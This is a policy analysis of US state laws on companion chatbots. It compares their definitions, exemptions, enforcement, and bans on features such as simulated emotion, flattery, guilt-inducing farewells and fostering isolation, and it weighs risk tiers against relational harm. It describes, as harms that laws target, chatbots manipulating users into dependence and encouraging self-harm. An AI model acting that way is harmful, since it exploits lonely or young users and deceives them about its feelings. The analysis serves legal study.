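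The provider of a chatbot that forgets everything between conversations could argue that California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) doesn't apply to it. The bill refers to the ability to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". It also requires a reminder to minors every three hours during "continuing" interactions, which suggests that an interaction is a whole conversation and not a single message. A chatbot without memory would struggle to sustain a relationship across conversations. This reading makes little difference for an assistant with memory.

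SB 243 also leaves "social needs" undefined. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025), disputes are likely over what counts as a sustained relationship, for instance when a customer keeps returning to the same chatbot. A customer who checks a delivery every week probably doesn't have such a relationship with the shop's chatbot. It is less clear whether she does if she also tells it about her divorce and it asks about that the following week.

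New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines AI companions by their design. A companion simulates a relationship by retaining information about earlier sessions and the user's preferences, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and sustaining an ongoing dialogue about personal matters. The definition joins these features with "and", so a system apparently has to have all three.

A provider might therefore avoid the law by removing one feature. Suppose Product A, the dedicated companion app, messages its user after a day of silence to ask whether she is lonely. If the provider removed these unprompted questions, it could argue that the app was no longer an AI companion, even though it still remembered what she had confided and spoke to her as a partner. Fewer emotional questions might be better for her, but she could lose the law's other protections. California's definition is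 harder to avoid this way because it doesn't require unprompted questions.

New York's law defines emotion recognition more broadly than the EU AI Act does. It includes software that interprets emotions in text, while the EU definition requires biometric data such as a voice or face. The broader definition does little to widen New York's companion category, because a system can fall within it without using emotion recognition.

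### "Used only for" and "primarily designed and marketed for"

The exemptions for work tools are especially important for general-purpose assistants. Fraser and colleagues conclude that California's law appears to cover ChatGPT, because people clearly don't use it only for productivity or technical assistance. They are unsure whether New York's law covers it. A provider could argue that ChatGPT is primarily a tool for efficiency and research, even if many people also use it for companionship.

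California's wording emphasizes how people use the product. The provider of Product B, the general-purpose assistant, could not defend itself by saying it sold the product for office work if its records showed users confiding in it every night. New York's wording emphasizes the provider's plans and advertising, much as the EU AI Act's concept of intended purpose does.

Fraser and colleagues argue that New York's ambiguous law should be read to cover assistants. They point out that many of the most serious cases involved general-purpose chatbots, and that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman has said ChatGPT may "act like a friend". These are good reasons to cover assistants, but a provider would have a reasonable defence because the word "primarily" allows a product to have a secondary use. According to OpenAI's internal count, only a minority of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice.

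The exemption applies only if the provider both designed and marketed the system primarily for the listed functions, which are efficiency, research and technical assistance. A company that began advertising its assistant mainly as a friend could lose the exemption without changing the software. It also isn't obvious that a chatbot for "almost anything" qualifies.

### Customer service, games and voice devices

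The exemptions keep companion laws from applying to other tools that use the same technology. For example, a shop's assistant for returns and parcel tracking may run on a language model that could be set up to act as a friend. Without an exemption, the shop might need a suicide-prevention protocol for that assistant.

California exempts a customer service chatbot only if people use it for nothing outside the purposes listed in the law. A shop could therefore lose the exemption if its chatbot also chats about other subjects. New York's 2025 law likewise exempts a customer service system only if the business uses it "solely" for that purpose. Its looser "primarily" test applies only to efficiency, research and technical tools.

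SB 243 exempts a game character only if its replies are limited to the game and it cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation on unrelated topics. A blacksmith character who discusses swords could be exempt, but not if he could also comfort a player about being bullied at school. These conditions stop a provider from avoiding the law by putting a companion inside a game.

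The exemption for voice devices covers a stand-alone speaker that acts as a voice-activated assistant, but only if it doesn't sustain a relationship or produce replies that are likely to "elicit emotional responses". A speaker that sets timers and turns off lights would normally qualify. If a software update let it remember its owner's bereavement and ask how she was coping, it would probably lose the exemption. The emotional-response condition is very broad, since even a good joke elicits an emotional response. A device that loses the exemption counts as a companion only if it also meets the main definition.

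The definition in California's SB 243 may also cover AI toys, which Canada's Bill C-34 doesn't clearly cover. SB 243 doesn't require a companion to be available through a website or app, so a talking bear that remembers what a child tells it could qualify. The manufacturer might still argue that the bear isn't a "companion chatbot platform", the term SB 243 uses to identify who has duties.

### States that cover conversation in general

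In some states, a chatbot can count as a companion without having a relationship with the user. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) find in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that the laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover chatbots that simulate "human conversation and interaction" through text, audio or video. Most of the other laws require human-like features and a relationship across several interactions.

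In *Chatbot laws*, Eichen and Leong (2026) also identify a group of states with especially broad definitions, but leave out Connecticut. They describe the laws in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska as covering conversational AI services that are open to the public and primarily simulate human conversation. The services don't have to be companion apps or designed to sustain relationships.

This wording probably covers Product B from launch because, although its provider sells it for work, it does that work by conversing with people. Nobody would have to show that a user was attached to it or that it could meet her social needs. The word "primarily" could still exclude some products, such as a spreadsheet program with a small chat window, because its main function is not conversation.

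A broad definition covers many chatbots that pose little risk of dependence, such as one that recommends recipes. This is less of a problem if the duties are light. Telling users that they are talking to AI takes little effort, and even a recipe chatbot may occasionally receive a message from someone in crisis. A state that wanted to restrict how chatbots express affection or remember users would have more reason to define the covered products carefully.

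Several bills have used other tests. Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (2026) describes one group of bills covering systems that can accept open-ended input and generate content that isn't predetermined. Most of those bills exclude chatbots that reply only on narrow topics. Utah's HB 28 would have covered chatbots that give human-like responses, are likely to be used by minors and have at least a million monthly users.

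The Utah test is close to a risk tier for companions because it uses facts about the product and its audience as indicators of risk. But a threshold of a million users would exclude a small app that makes its users highly dependent.

State laws assign responsibility more simply than the EU AI Act does. According to Eichen and Leong, these laws regulate the operator, the organisation that makes the chatbot available to the public, regardless of who built the underlying model. The company behind a small companion app can't avoid its duties by saying it only licensed the model. An earlier version of Colorado's chatbot bill also specified that an app store or search engine does not become an operator just by giving people access to a chatbot.

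### Twelve states and a ban in Texas

Tobey and colleagues counted 12 states with companion laws on 1 September 2026. Two of those states have since added a second law, so there are now at least 14 such laws.

| State | When its companion law takes effect |
|---|---|
| New York | 5 November 2025; a second law on 1 January 2027 |
| California | 1 January 2026 for most duties; Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law on 10 September 2026 |
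| Hawaii | Already in effect by 1 September 2026 |
| Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington | 2027 |

The dates for the first New York and California laws come from the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) and the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. OpenAI supports California's second law, which is named after Adam Raine (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

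New York's second law protects only minors. It covers almost any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, and it exempts work tools only if they can't discuss other topics (New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026)).

JCOTS counted 16 states in July, but it probably used different categories. Tobey and colleagues separately list at least eight laws that cover only mental health chatbots, including laws in Nevada, Utah and Illinois. Some states require chatbots to identify themselves as AI but have no broader companion law. The numbers could grow in 2027, because legislators introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

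The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, does not define companion chatbots, but it contains a general ban that applies to chatbots. It prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to incite or encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes.

The Texas ban includes every chatbot in principle but would rarely apply to relational harm because it requires intent. Even if a chatbot encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts for months, the state would have to show that the developer or deployer intended it to do so, and a provider that wants to keep users talking would not normally have that aim. The ban covers isolation or dependence only if they are part of an intentional attempt to cause one of the listed harms. The EU ban on manipulation is broader because it also covers unintended effects.

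### Lobbying over the exemptions

Technology companies have tried to influence which chatbots these laws cover. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reported that bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska closely resembled Oregon's new law but had similar changes that favoured companies. Five of the bills, all but Georgia's, exempted chatbots inside another service. Transformer said the exemption could let companies such as Google and Meta avoid the rules for some popular chatbots.

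Such an exemption is hard to justify as a way to separate companions from other tools, because a person can become attached to a chatbot inside a social network as easily as to one with its own app. Snapchat's My AI, for example, is built into a service that many teenagers use every day. An exemption for a help window that answers questions about privacy settings would make more sense.

Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives suggested changes to the Hawaii bill at a hearing. Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors responded to Transformer's questions about the exemptions or Google's role in shaping the bills. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight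 Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, called the bills part of a familiar lobbying strategy in which companies supply the text.

The bills' similar wording suggests coordination. Legislators often copy laws from other states, which would explain the resemblance to Oregon's law, but not why several bills departed from it in the same ways. Google supported the bills and took part in the debate, but that doesn't establish that it wrote them.

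Colorado legislators considered an amendment that would require some protections only if they were "technically feasible". A provider usually knows much more than the state about what is technically feasible. Montoya, a bereaved mother, said that technology companies had "undoubtedly" made the law behind the scenes, according to the Miami Herald. This is an allegation, but her objection to the wording doesn't depend on who proposed it. She asked Polis to veto the bill, but he signed it.

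Some of the final laws differ from the bills that Transformer described. All six states except Arizona now have companion laws, but Nebraska passed its rules through a different bill. In March, the Future of Privacy Forum listed Hawaii's bill among those with extensive exemptions. Tobey and colleagues later found that Hawaii's enacted law was the only one of the 12 without exceptions for business use or other narrow functions, so legislators apparently removed most of the exemptions before the bill became law.

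### Federal attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration has tried to limit state regulation of AI but has treated child safety as an exception. In a December 2025 executive order, it called for a national framework and asked Congress not to override state laws on "child safety protection" (MultiState, *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026*, 2026). The Justice Department also set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the White House made a legislative proposal in March 2026.

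An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, says only Congress or a court can override state AI laws, and neither had done so by June. The court order that temporarily blocked Colorado's AI Act did not decide that question. In late October, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reported that Trump had warned states not to regulate AI but that Congress was still doing little to regulate it.

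The exception for child safety may not protect every companion law. Many of the laws combine duties for all users with extra duties for minors, so a future federal statute could preserve the extra duties and override the rest. New York's 2025 law and Rhode Island's law seem especially likely to be overridden, because Tobey and colleagues found that they give minors no extra protection. Keeping New York's rules only for minors would be odd, since suicidal adults would lose the same protection.

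Congress could also replace state laws with a stricter federal one. The Senate Judiciary Committee has unanimously advanced the GUARD Act, which would require disclosures and ban AI companions for minors. MultiState says the act could override state laws. If it did, the effect on adults would depend heavily on whether Congress included crisis measures for them or let states keep their own.

### Products A and B under the state laws

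Product A meets California's definition because its persona remembers the user and can meet some of her social needs. It probably also meets New York's 2025 definition if the messages it sends after a day of silence include unprompted questions about her emotions. Colorado and the other states with broad definitions would cover it simply because it converses with the public. Its provider is the operator even if another company supplied the model.

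Product B almost certainly counts as a companion in California because it can sustain a relationship, as its user's nightly conversations show, and people don't use it only for work. The states with broad definitions would probably cover it too, even if no one had become attached to it. An exemption for chatbots inside other services could change the result if the provider offered the assistant only as part of an email program.

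New York's 2025 law probably exempts Product B, because its provider designed and advertised it mainly for office work and study. The provider would have a weaker case for the exemption if it started marketing the assistant as company for lonely users. The user calls the assistant her partner, but that wouldn't remove the exemption. If she were 15, New York's second law would cover the assistant from January 2027, because it can talk with her about many subjects besides homework.

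## What do laws that regulate relationship features require?

Most US companion laws require a provider to disclose that its chatbot is AI and to respond when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. A newer group of laws also restricts how chatbots behave towards minors, for instance by forbidding them to make minors feel guilty for leaving. New York's second companion law, the strictest, will bar twelve features from 1 January 2027, including simulated emotion and flattery, unless the provider has established that the user is an adult. The other laws give adults little beyond disclosure and crisis measures.

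The table compares what four states require for users under 18.

| | California, SB 243 | Oregon | Washington | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reminder in long conversations | Every three hours | Every three hours | Every hour | Every hour |
| Who counts as a minor | Users the provider knows are under 18 | Users it knows or has reason to believe are under 18 | Known minors, and users of products aimed at minors | Users it knows or has reason to believe are under 18 |
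| Limits on prolonging use or attachment | None | Some rewards, and simulated emotional dependence | Manipulative engagement techniques | Manipulative engagement techniques |
| Can users sue? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### Telling users that they are talking to AI

The lightest duty is to disclose that the chatbot is not human. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*, California and Oregon require a general notice only if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, while Washington requires one at the start of every interaction. Connecticut also uses the reasonable-person test. Under Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), a provider can also comply by keeping a written notice on the screen throughout the conversation.

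California's repeated reminders apply to "continuing" interactions, but it is unclear whether a user who leaves for a few minutes and comes back has started a new one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* suggests that hourly reminders could become the default for adults too, because a single schedule is easier to run.

Disclosure corrects only the mistaken belief that a chatbot is a person, which few attached users hold. Fraser and colleagues point out that people can bond with a chatbot even when they know it is software. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people grew attached to warm chatbots while answering questions about AI companionship, so they are very unlikely to have mistaken the chatbots for humans.

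Neither Kirk's trial nor the one by MIT and OpenAI varied whether people saw reminders, so neither tested how much an hourly notice would help. A notice might prompt a teenager to look at the clock, but it might also upset someone who is talking to a chatbot because nobody else is awake. California and Oregon require chatbots to suggest a break when they show minors the reminder. That suggestion seems more useful than the reminder itself because it addresses how long minors have been talking, not what they believe about the chatbot.

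### Responding to a crisis

All four states also require a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to help, such as the 988 crisis line. These duties protect adults as well as minors.

The states differ most on what should happen when a referral doesn't work. Oregon requires "additional intervention" if a user continues to express distress, but doesn't define the term. The Future of Privacy Forum contrasts this with a failed Virginia bill that would have required reasonable efforts to notify emergency services or the police in some high-risk cases. Connecticut requires a second referral, to mental health services and in line with clinical best practice. Either approach is better than repeating the same phone number, though providers may struggle to know what would satisfy Oregon's rule.

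Washington's protocol also covers eating disorders. A provider must therefore distinguish a teenager who wants a balanced diet from one looking for ways to starve herself, and a cautious provider may refuse to help either.

Some states also require providers to report how often they use their crisis protocols. From July 2027, California providers must send these reports every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. The reports could show how often companion users reach a crisis, but not whether the chatbot contributed to it or whether a referral helped.

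### Bans on manipulative techniques

Oregon and Washington went beyond California's model in March 2026, with laws that take effect on 1 January 2027 (Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) compares the three). Washington's HB 2225 requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. The version that the state's House passed, Washington State Legislature's *An Act Relating to regulation of artificial intelligence companion chatbots* (2026), lists eight:

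- prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship;
- excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use;
- imitating a romantic partnership;
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, cut down or delete the account;
- promoting isolation from family or friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot;
- encouraging minors to keep information from parents or other trusted adults;
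- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the minor needs to return often;
- presenting gifts or purchases as necessary to maintain the relationship.

The fourth item describes the guilty goodbye almost exactly. It also has the best evidence, from De Freitas and colleagues' work on farewells, but their participants were adults and Washington's rule protects only minors. The 40-year-old woman who says goodnight to Product A, the dedicated companion app, would get a reminder every three hours, but the rule would not stop the messages that keep her awake.

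Other items are harder to apply. The law doesn't define excessive praise, and its rule on secrets could cause harm in an abusive home. If a girl plans to ask a teacher for help, a chatbot that advises her not to tell her violent father would be encouraging her to withhold information from a parent. A provider could reasonably argue that this advice doesn't prolong an emotional relationship, but a filter built to catch the phrase "don't tell your parents" would still block it.

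Oregon's law mainly targets rewards that reinforce or prolong use. It also forbids outputs to minors that "simulate emotional dependence", which would plausibly cover a chatbot that claims it can't cope alone. The phrase is open-ended, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, but it describes what the chatbot does, so an investigator could look for violations in a transcript without assessing the user's mental health.

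### Connecticut's abandoned capability test

Connecticut nearly adopted a much stricter rule. An April 2026 committee version of the General Assembly's bill would have barred providers from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 if it was reasonably foreseeable that the product was "capable of" certain behaviours. These included encouraging self-harm, engaging in romantic interaction and putting validation of a user's beliefs ahead of facts or safety.

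A language model can produce almost any sentence, and training and filters make a dangerous reply less likely but can't rule it out. A provider whose chatbot gave one dangerous reply in a million conversations could therefore have failed the test, however good its safeguards were. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) argues that the rule might have worked as a ban on providing chatbots to minors, and notes that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a similar California bill in 2025 over the same concern. Such a ban would have been an accidental result of the wording, though a legislator might defend a deliberate one as a precaution. It could have stopped minors from using chatbots for homework help as well as for romantic companionship.

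The legislature replaced the test before passing the bill, though DLA Piper's alert, published days after the final vote, still describes the old version. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) also keeps the word "capable" in its headings, but its text describes the new duty. The Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026) announced on 2 June that the bill had become law.

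Under the enacted law, a provider that knows or has reason to believe a user is under 18 must have measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the listed behaviour. This is a test of effort, so one bad reply doesn't automatically break the law. It also lets the industry influence how much effort is enough, and the industry's standards, which hardly exist yet, could turn out to be low. The legislature dropped the clause on validating beliefs and added eight manipulative techniques that closely follow Washington's list.

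Connecticut's ban is narrower than Washington's in one respect, because it covers only techniques "intended to extend interaction". A provider could argue that its model learned in training to make users feel guilty about leaving, and that nobody intended it. The enacted law also applies only to chatbots that can sustain a relationship across interactions, although Tobey and colleagues group Connecticut with the states that cover conversation in general.

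### New York's twelve prohibited features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second companion law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026. The table paraphrases the twelve features in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and gives an invented example of each.

| | Prohibited feature | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a | Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions | It claims to have had a lonely day |
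| b | Stating or implying a personal or professional relationship, or a role of authority | It calls itself the user's best friend |
| c | Personal opinions or emotional appeals, even if the user asks for them | It names its favourite band |
| d | Flattery or sycophancy | It calls a weak essay brilliant |
| e | Unprompted questions or comments about the user's emotions | It asks a user who wants help with algebra if she is sad |
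| f | Using health or personal information that the user gave over 12 hours ago or in an earlier session | It mentions last week's quarrel |
| g | Deceiving minors about being a machine without feelings | It claims to have become conscious |
| h | Other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, as the attorney general specifies | Depends on future regulations |
| i | Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug or alcohol abuse | It congratulates a user on skipping meals |
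| j | Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help | It tells a user not to see a counsellor |
| k | Optimising engagement in a way that overrides safety guardrails | It keeps a user in crisis talking when it should refer her to a helpline |
| l | Sexually explicit material | It takes part in explicit role-play |

Almost nobody defends the last four features, but the first eight are mostly what makes a chatbot a companion. Items (e) and (f) restrict features that New York's 2025 law uses to define an AI companion. Product A could hardly remain a companion for a 15-year-old in New York, even though the law doesn't set a minimum age.

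The law treats users of unknown age as minors. A provider may offer the twelve features only if it doesn't know the user to be a minor and has used an approved method to determine that she isn't one. It therefore gains nothing by not finding out a user's age, though it might under California's SB 243, which depends on actual knowledge. Until detailed state rules on age checks are in effect, the method must reasonably guard against circumvention. A provider can accept a user's word that she is a minor, but not that she is an adult.

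A provider must offer more than one way to check age, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the provider. The provider must delete the information straight after the check, unless another law requires otherwise. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies have little time to prepare, since the law takes effect about nine weeks after Hochul signed it.

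Only the attorney general enforces the law. She can seek civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, damages, restitution and an order to give up profits. She can also ask a court to make a company destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, and can act if a company appears about to violate the law. The law doesn't say whether violations are counted by feature, user or message, so the total penalty for a popular chatbot could be minor or large enough to threaten the business.

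### "I missed you"

Suppose a 15-year-old in New York tells Product A on Monday that her parents are separating. On Wednesday she opens the app and types only a greeting. The chatbot replies that it missed her and asks whether she is still upset about her parents.

That reply probably contains four prohibited features. The chatbot says it missed her, which suggests that it has human emotions (a) and implies a personal relationship with her (b). It asks, unprompted, whether she is upset (e), and the question uses a personal matter she disclosed in an earlier session, more than 12 hours before (f). The attorney general might also argue that "I missed you" is an emotional appeal (c), though this is less certain because the chatbot asked for nothing.

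The other states would treat the same reply more leniently. California's SB 243 allows it. Washington's list of eight techniques is open, so an authority could argue that the greeting prolongs an emotional relationship, but the greeting fits none of the listed techniques well. The rule on simulated loneliness is a poor fit because it applies when a user wants to leave, and this user has just arrived.

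New York has a good reason to prohibit the first half of the reply. The chatbot did not miss her, and a teenager who believes her absence causes pain may feel obliged to return. The second half is different, because a school counsellor who remembered the separation and asked about it would be doing the job well.

The memory rule could even be dangerous. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, reports an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. The chatbot might not be allowed to use its memory of the allergy to warn her. The same problem would arise if the 15-year-old had mentioned suicidal thoughts on Monday. The proposed EU KIDS Act also limits memory for minors but makes an exception for safety. New York's law should include the same exception, which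 it currently lacks.

### China's rules for users of all ages

China's 2026 measures on human-like interactive services address induced dependence among all users. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 prohibited providers from designing services to replace social contact, control users psychologically or induce dependence. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, an easy way to leave, and further protections for minors.

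Such rules could help the 40-year-old who can't stop using Product A at night. Most US states require only a notice and a crisis line for that user. But the draft expected providers to assess users' emotions and how dependent they are, which means analysing very intimate conversations. The US approach gives adults more privacy and more freedom to choose an affectionate chatbot, but less protection if the provider exploits their attachment.

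### Vagueness, free speech and age checks

Critics' most convincing objection to New York's law is that it is vague. In another of the Future of Privacy Forum's examples, a child tells a chatbot something and it answers that it is proud of her for doing so. A provider could see this as ordinary encouragement, but the attorney general might see it as flattery. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the forum, told Levy that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

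The law also refers to features that produce the listed outputs "at any point", so a single stray message might violate it. A provider could argue that one message is not a "design feature", but the text is unclear on this. California's newest chatbot law generally requires reasonable measures. A similar standard in New York would remove much of the uncertainty without permitting any of the twelve features. The attorney general could also clarify the terms by regulation.

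Business groups say the law covers too much. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, written about an earlier version, objected that the bill included tutoring tools and coding assistants that pose none of the dangers of companions. This is a fair criticism of the ban on opinions, because a pupil who asks which of two opening paragraphs is better wants a judgement, and the answer seems unlikely to make her dependent. It is a weaker criticism of the ban on claiming human emotions, which a coding assistant can obey without becoming less useful.

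Legislators have answered mainly by pointing to the deaths. Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, said "We cannot look New York parents in the eyes any longer" and tell them the state isn't taking their children's safety seriously (Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*). The Assembly passed the bill unanimously. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed it with the attorney general's office and the campaign group Common Sense Media, using what the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill* calls the most current research. The deaths justify acting before the evidence is complete, but pointing to them doesn't address the objection that providers can't tell what the law forbids.

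Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, argues that the law's vague language raises problems under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. New York's rule on opinions looks most vulnerable to a free-speech objection, because it forbids a kind of expression whether or not it harms anyone. DLA Piper raised a similar concern about Connecticut's discarded clause on validating beliefs, because enforcing it would have required the state to decide which beliefs were false.

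Most of these rules have yet to take effect, so courts have had little chance to consider them. In May 2025, the federal judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The case later settled. Decisions on social media laws have been less favorable to states. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, courts have blocked a Virginia limit on minors' daily use and a Colorado law that required warnings. A notice that a chatbot is AI should be easier to defend than a health warning, because nobody disputes that the chatbot is AI.

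New York's law has a severability clause, so its other rules could survive if a court struck down only the rule on opinions. Washington's law has one too, but Oregon's does not.

Adults may have to prove their age to keep the restricted features, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*. The privacy safeguards reduce this burden but don't remove it, and people who confide in a chatbot have more reason than most to avoid linking it to their identity. In June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. States were already allowed to keep that material from children, whereas much of what New York restricts is ordinary conversation.

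A provider could also avoid checking ages by removing the features for everyone in New York. Product B, the general-purpose assistant, might then stop calling its adult user its partner and stop remembering her rejections in January. This would protect her more than any other US law does, though she didn't ask for it. It could also hurt her, as retiring GPT-4o hurt users who had grown attached to it.

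### The first enforcement cases

The most prominent government case so far relies on older laws. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT violated their consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults, according to Levy. One activist called it the most significant coordinated state action yet against an AI company. The suit mainly targets the company's safety claims, but also its models' imitation of human emotion.

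Consumer protection law has a clear advantage here because it protects adults and applies to a general-purpose assistant whether or not it counts as a companion. But the states must persuade a court that simulated affection is unfair or deceptive. Their case on the safety claims is more conventional, since a court can compare what OpenAI promised with what it knew, and they could win it without proving anything about relationships.

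The new laws remove part of this burden. From January 2027, Washington and Connecticut will treat a breach of their companion rules as an unfair or deceptive practice. If a provider lets its chatbot make a 15-year-old feel guilty for leaving, Connecticut's attorney general will have to prove that the provider's safeguards fell short of industry standards, but not that the tactic was unfair or harmed the child. Private suits may come before state suits in California and Oregon, where users can claim $1,000 per violation or their actual damages. In California, users must first show that the violation injured them, which may be difficult if the provider only failed to display a reminder.

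## Can a risk tier capture harms that come from a relationship?

Legislators can use a risk tier to identify products that are likely to cause relational harm, but not to identify which users are being harmed. Existing tiers mostly miss companion chatbots because they are based on a product's declared purpose and whether it is used to make decisions about people. Legislators could use other criteria, as Australia already does. General-purpose assistants are harder to classify because most people use them safely and a few come to depend on them, but a tier applies to the whole product.

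A risk tier only determines which duties each provider has. Several arguments against tiers are really about those duties, or about how someone would prove a claim in court.

### Purpose is declared, but companionship emerges

A provider declares its product's purpose before launch, but users often start using it as a companion later. Eom and colleagues call companionship an emergent use of assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Teo and colleagues cite an MIT study in which people grew attached to chatbots over time without having sought a companion. Product B, the invented office assistant whose user came to call it her partner, fits this pattern.

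Providers can also change how they describe a product. According to SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC, Character.AI's home page once promised "AI that feels alive", while the company now advertises "an infinite playground for your imagination". The service may have changed too, but a law based on intended purpose gives weight to the new wording even if users keep having the same conversations.

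This is a flaw in the lists that legislators have written, and they could fix it without giving up tiers. Canada's Bill C-34 and California's SB 243 both cover chatbots based on what they can do, and a tier could use the same test. A tier can also depend on actual use, as in the EU's Digital Services Act, where the strictest duties depend on how many people use a service.

A test based on capability would put nearly all modern assistants in the same tier, because almost any of them can simulate a relationship. A test based on use could separate them better, but it would take effect only after people had become attached.

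### Harm builds up without a threshold

Teo and colleagues argue that the law deals well with "one-shot" harms, which cross a defined line at a known moment, but less well with harms that build gradually, as dependence did for the user of Product B. Dependence also develops differently from person to person.

Safety testing has the same weakness. As Nguyen and colleagues explain, most tests score a model's replies one at a time. Such a test would pass a sympathetic reply to someone who has quarrelled with a friend. It would also pass a hundred sympathetic replies that each encourage her to stay at home, though together they might do real damage.

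A regulator can classify a product without identifying the moment when it causes harm. Employers have to protect workers from noise even though no single hour in a loud factory makes a worker deaf. Teo and colleagues direct their argument mainly at the EU's ban on manipulation. It is much weaker against a risk tier, which can require a provider to study gradual effects before anyone has shown that they are serious.

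The flaw is relying on checks before launch. Legislators can correct this by requiring providers to monitor products in use, as the AI Act already does for high-risk systems. The comparison with noise is limited because researchers know roughly how much noise damages hearing, but not how much chatbot use causes harm. The evidence can therefore justify requiring providers to monitor long-term use, but not a fixed limit on use.

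### Vulnerability can arise from the relationship

Laws usually protect vulnerable people by defining in advance who counts as vulnerable. Teo and colleagues distinguish protection by group, such as people of a certain sex or age, by capacity, as with children, and by context, as with consumers buying goods. A companion chatbot may create a new vulnerability. A user may start to neglect her own needs to look after the chatbot's supposed ones. She may also be unable to give up the subscription, which leaves her exposed to price increases.

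Fraser and colleagues also argue that vulnerability depends on age, mental health, isolation and access to support rather than belonging to fixed classes of people, and that everyone is more vulnerable at some times than at others. The EU ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, by contrast, relies on a fixed list that does not cover loneliness by itself. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC point out that the list also omits grief, though companion apps may appeal most to lonely and grieving people.

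A tier can classify the product that makes people vulnerable without listing vulnerable people, much as the law controls opioid painkillers whoever takes them. A widow and a contented newlywed would then get the same protection from the same app. The argument is therefore sound against Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act but fairly weak against tiers in general.

Fraser's broad idea of vulnerability does complicate the duties within a tier. If anyone can become vulnerable, a provider that wants to give extra help to those who need it has to watch for signs of trouble in everyone's conversations. The idea also gives a regulator little help in deciding where to start. The paper partly accepts this, since it treats children and people in acute distress as the clearest cases for special protection.

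### Causation is hard to trace

If a chatbot's user loses her job, her sleep and several friends in the same year, it may be hard to tell what part the chatbot played. Teo and colleagues note that gradual harms can seem unconnected to any particular cause. Responsibility is also hard to assign because users help to make the chatbot more agreeable. Developers train models partly on ratings of their replies, and people tend to rate reassuring replies highly.

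Nguyen and colleagues studied conversations that show how hard the question can be. One participant told a chatbot that they had not realised how lonely they were until they started talking to it. The chatbot may have worsened the loneliness or helped the person recognise it. In another, a chatbot encouraged a woman to see a therapist, and she replied that she could not afford one and was beginning to hate herself. The researchers linked her distress to the exchange, but few people would call the advice wrong.

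Even so, the link between a chatbot and a user's distress can sometimes be identified. The researchers counted harm only if it was meaningfully connected with the chatbot, and left out troubles that users reported from elsewhere in their lives. The people coding the conversations agreed fairly well about harm before they discussed their disagreements, with a median score of 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that an investigator with access to the transcripts could often make a reasonable judgement about the link, though it doesn't prove causation.

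Proof about individuals matters most in a lawsuit, while a legislator creating a risk tier needs evidence about users in general. The objection is stronger here, because the trials and surveys so far do not establish lasting harm to the average adult. Better studies could fill this gap. For now, lawmakers have more reason to impose duties that are cheap to meet or that produce evidence, such as crisis measures and monitoring, than the full set of high-risk obligations.

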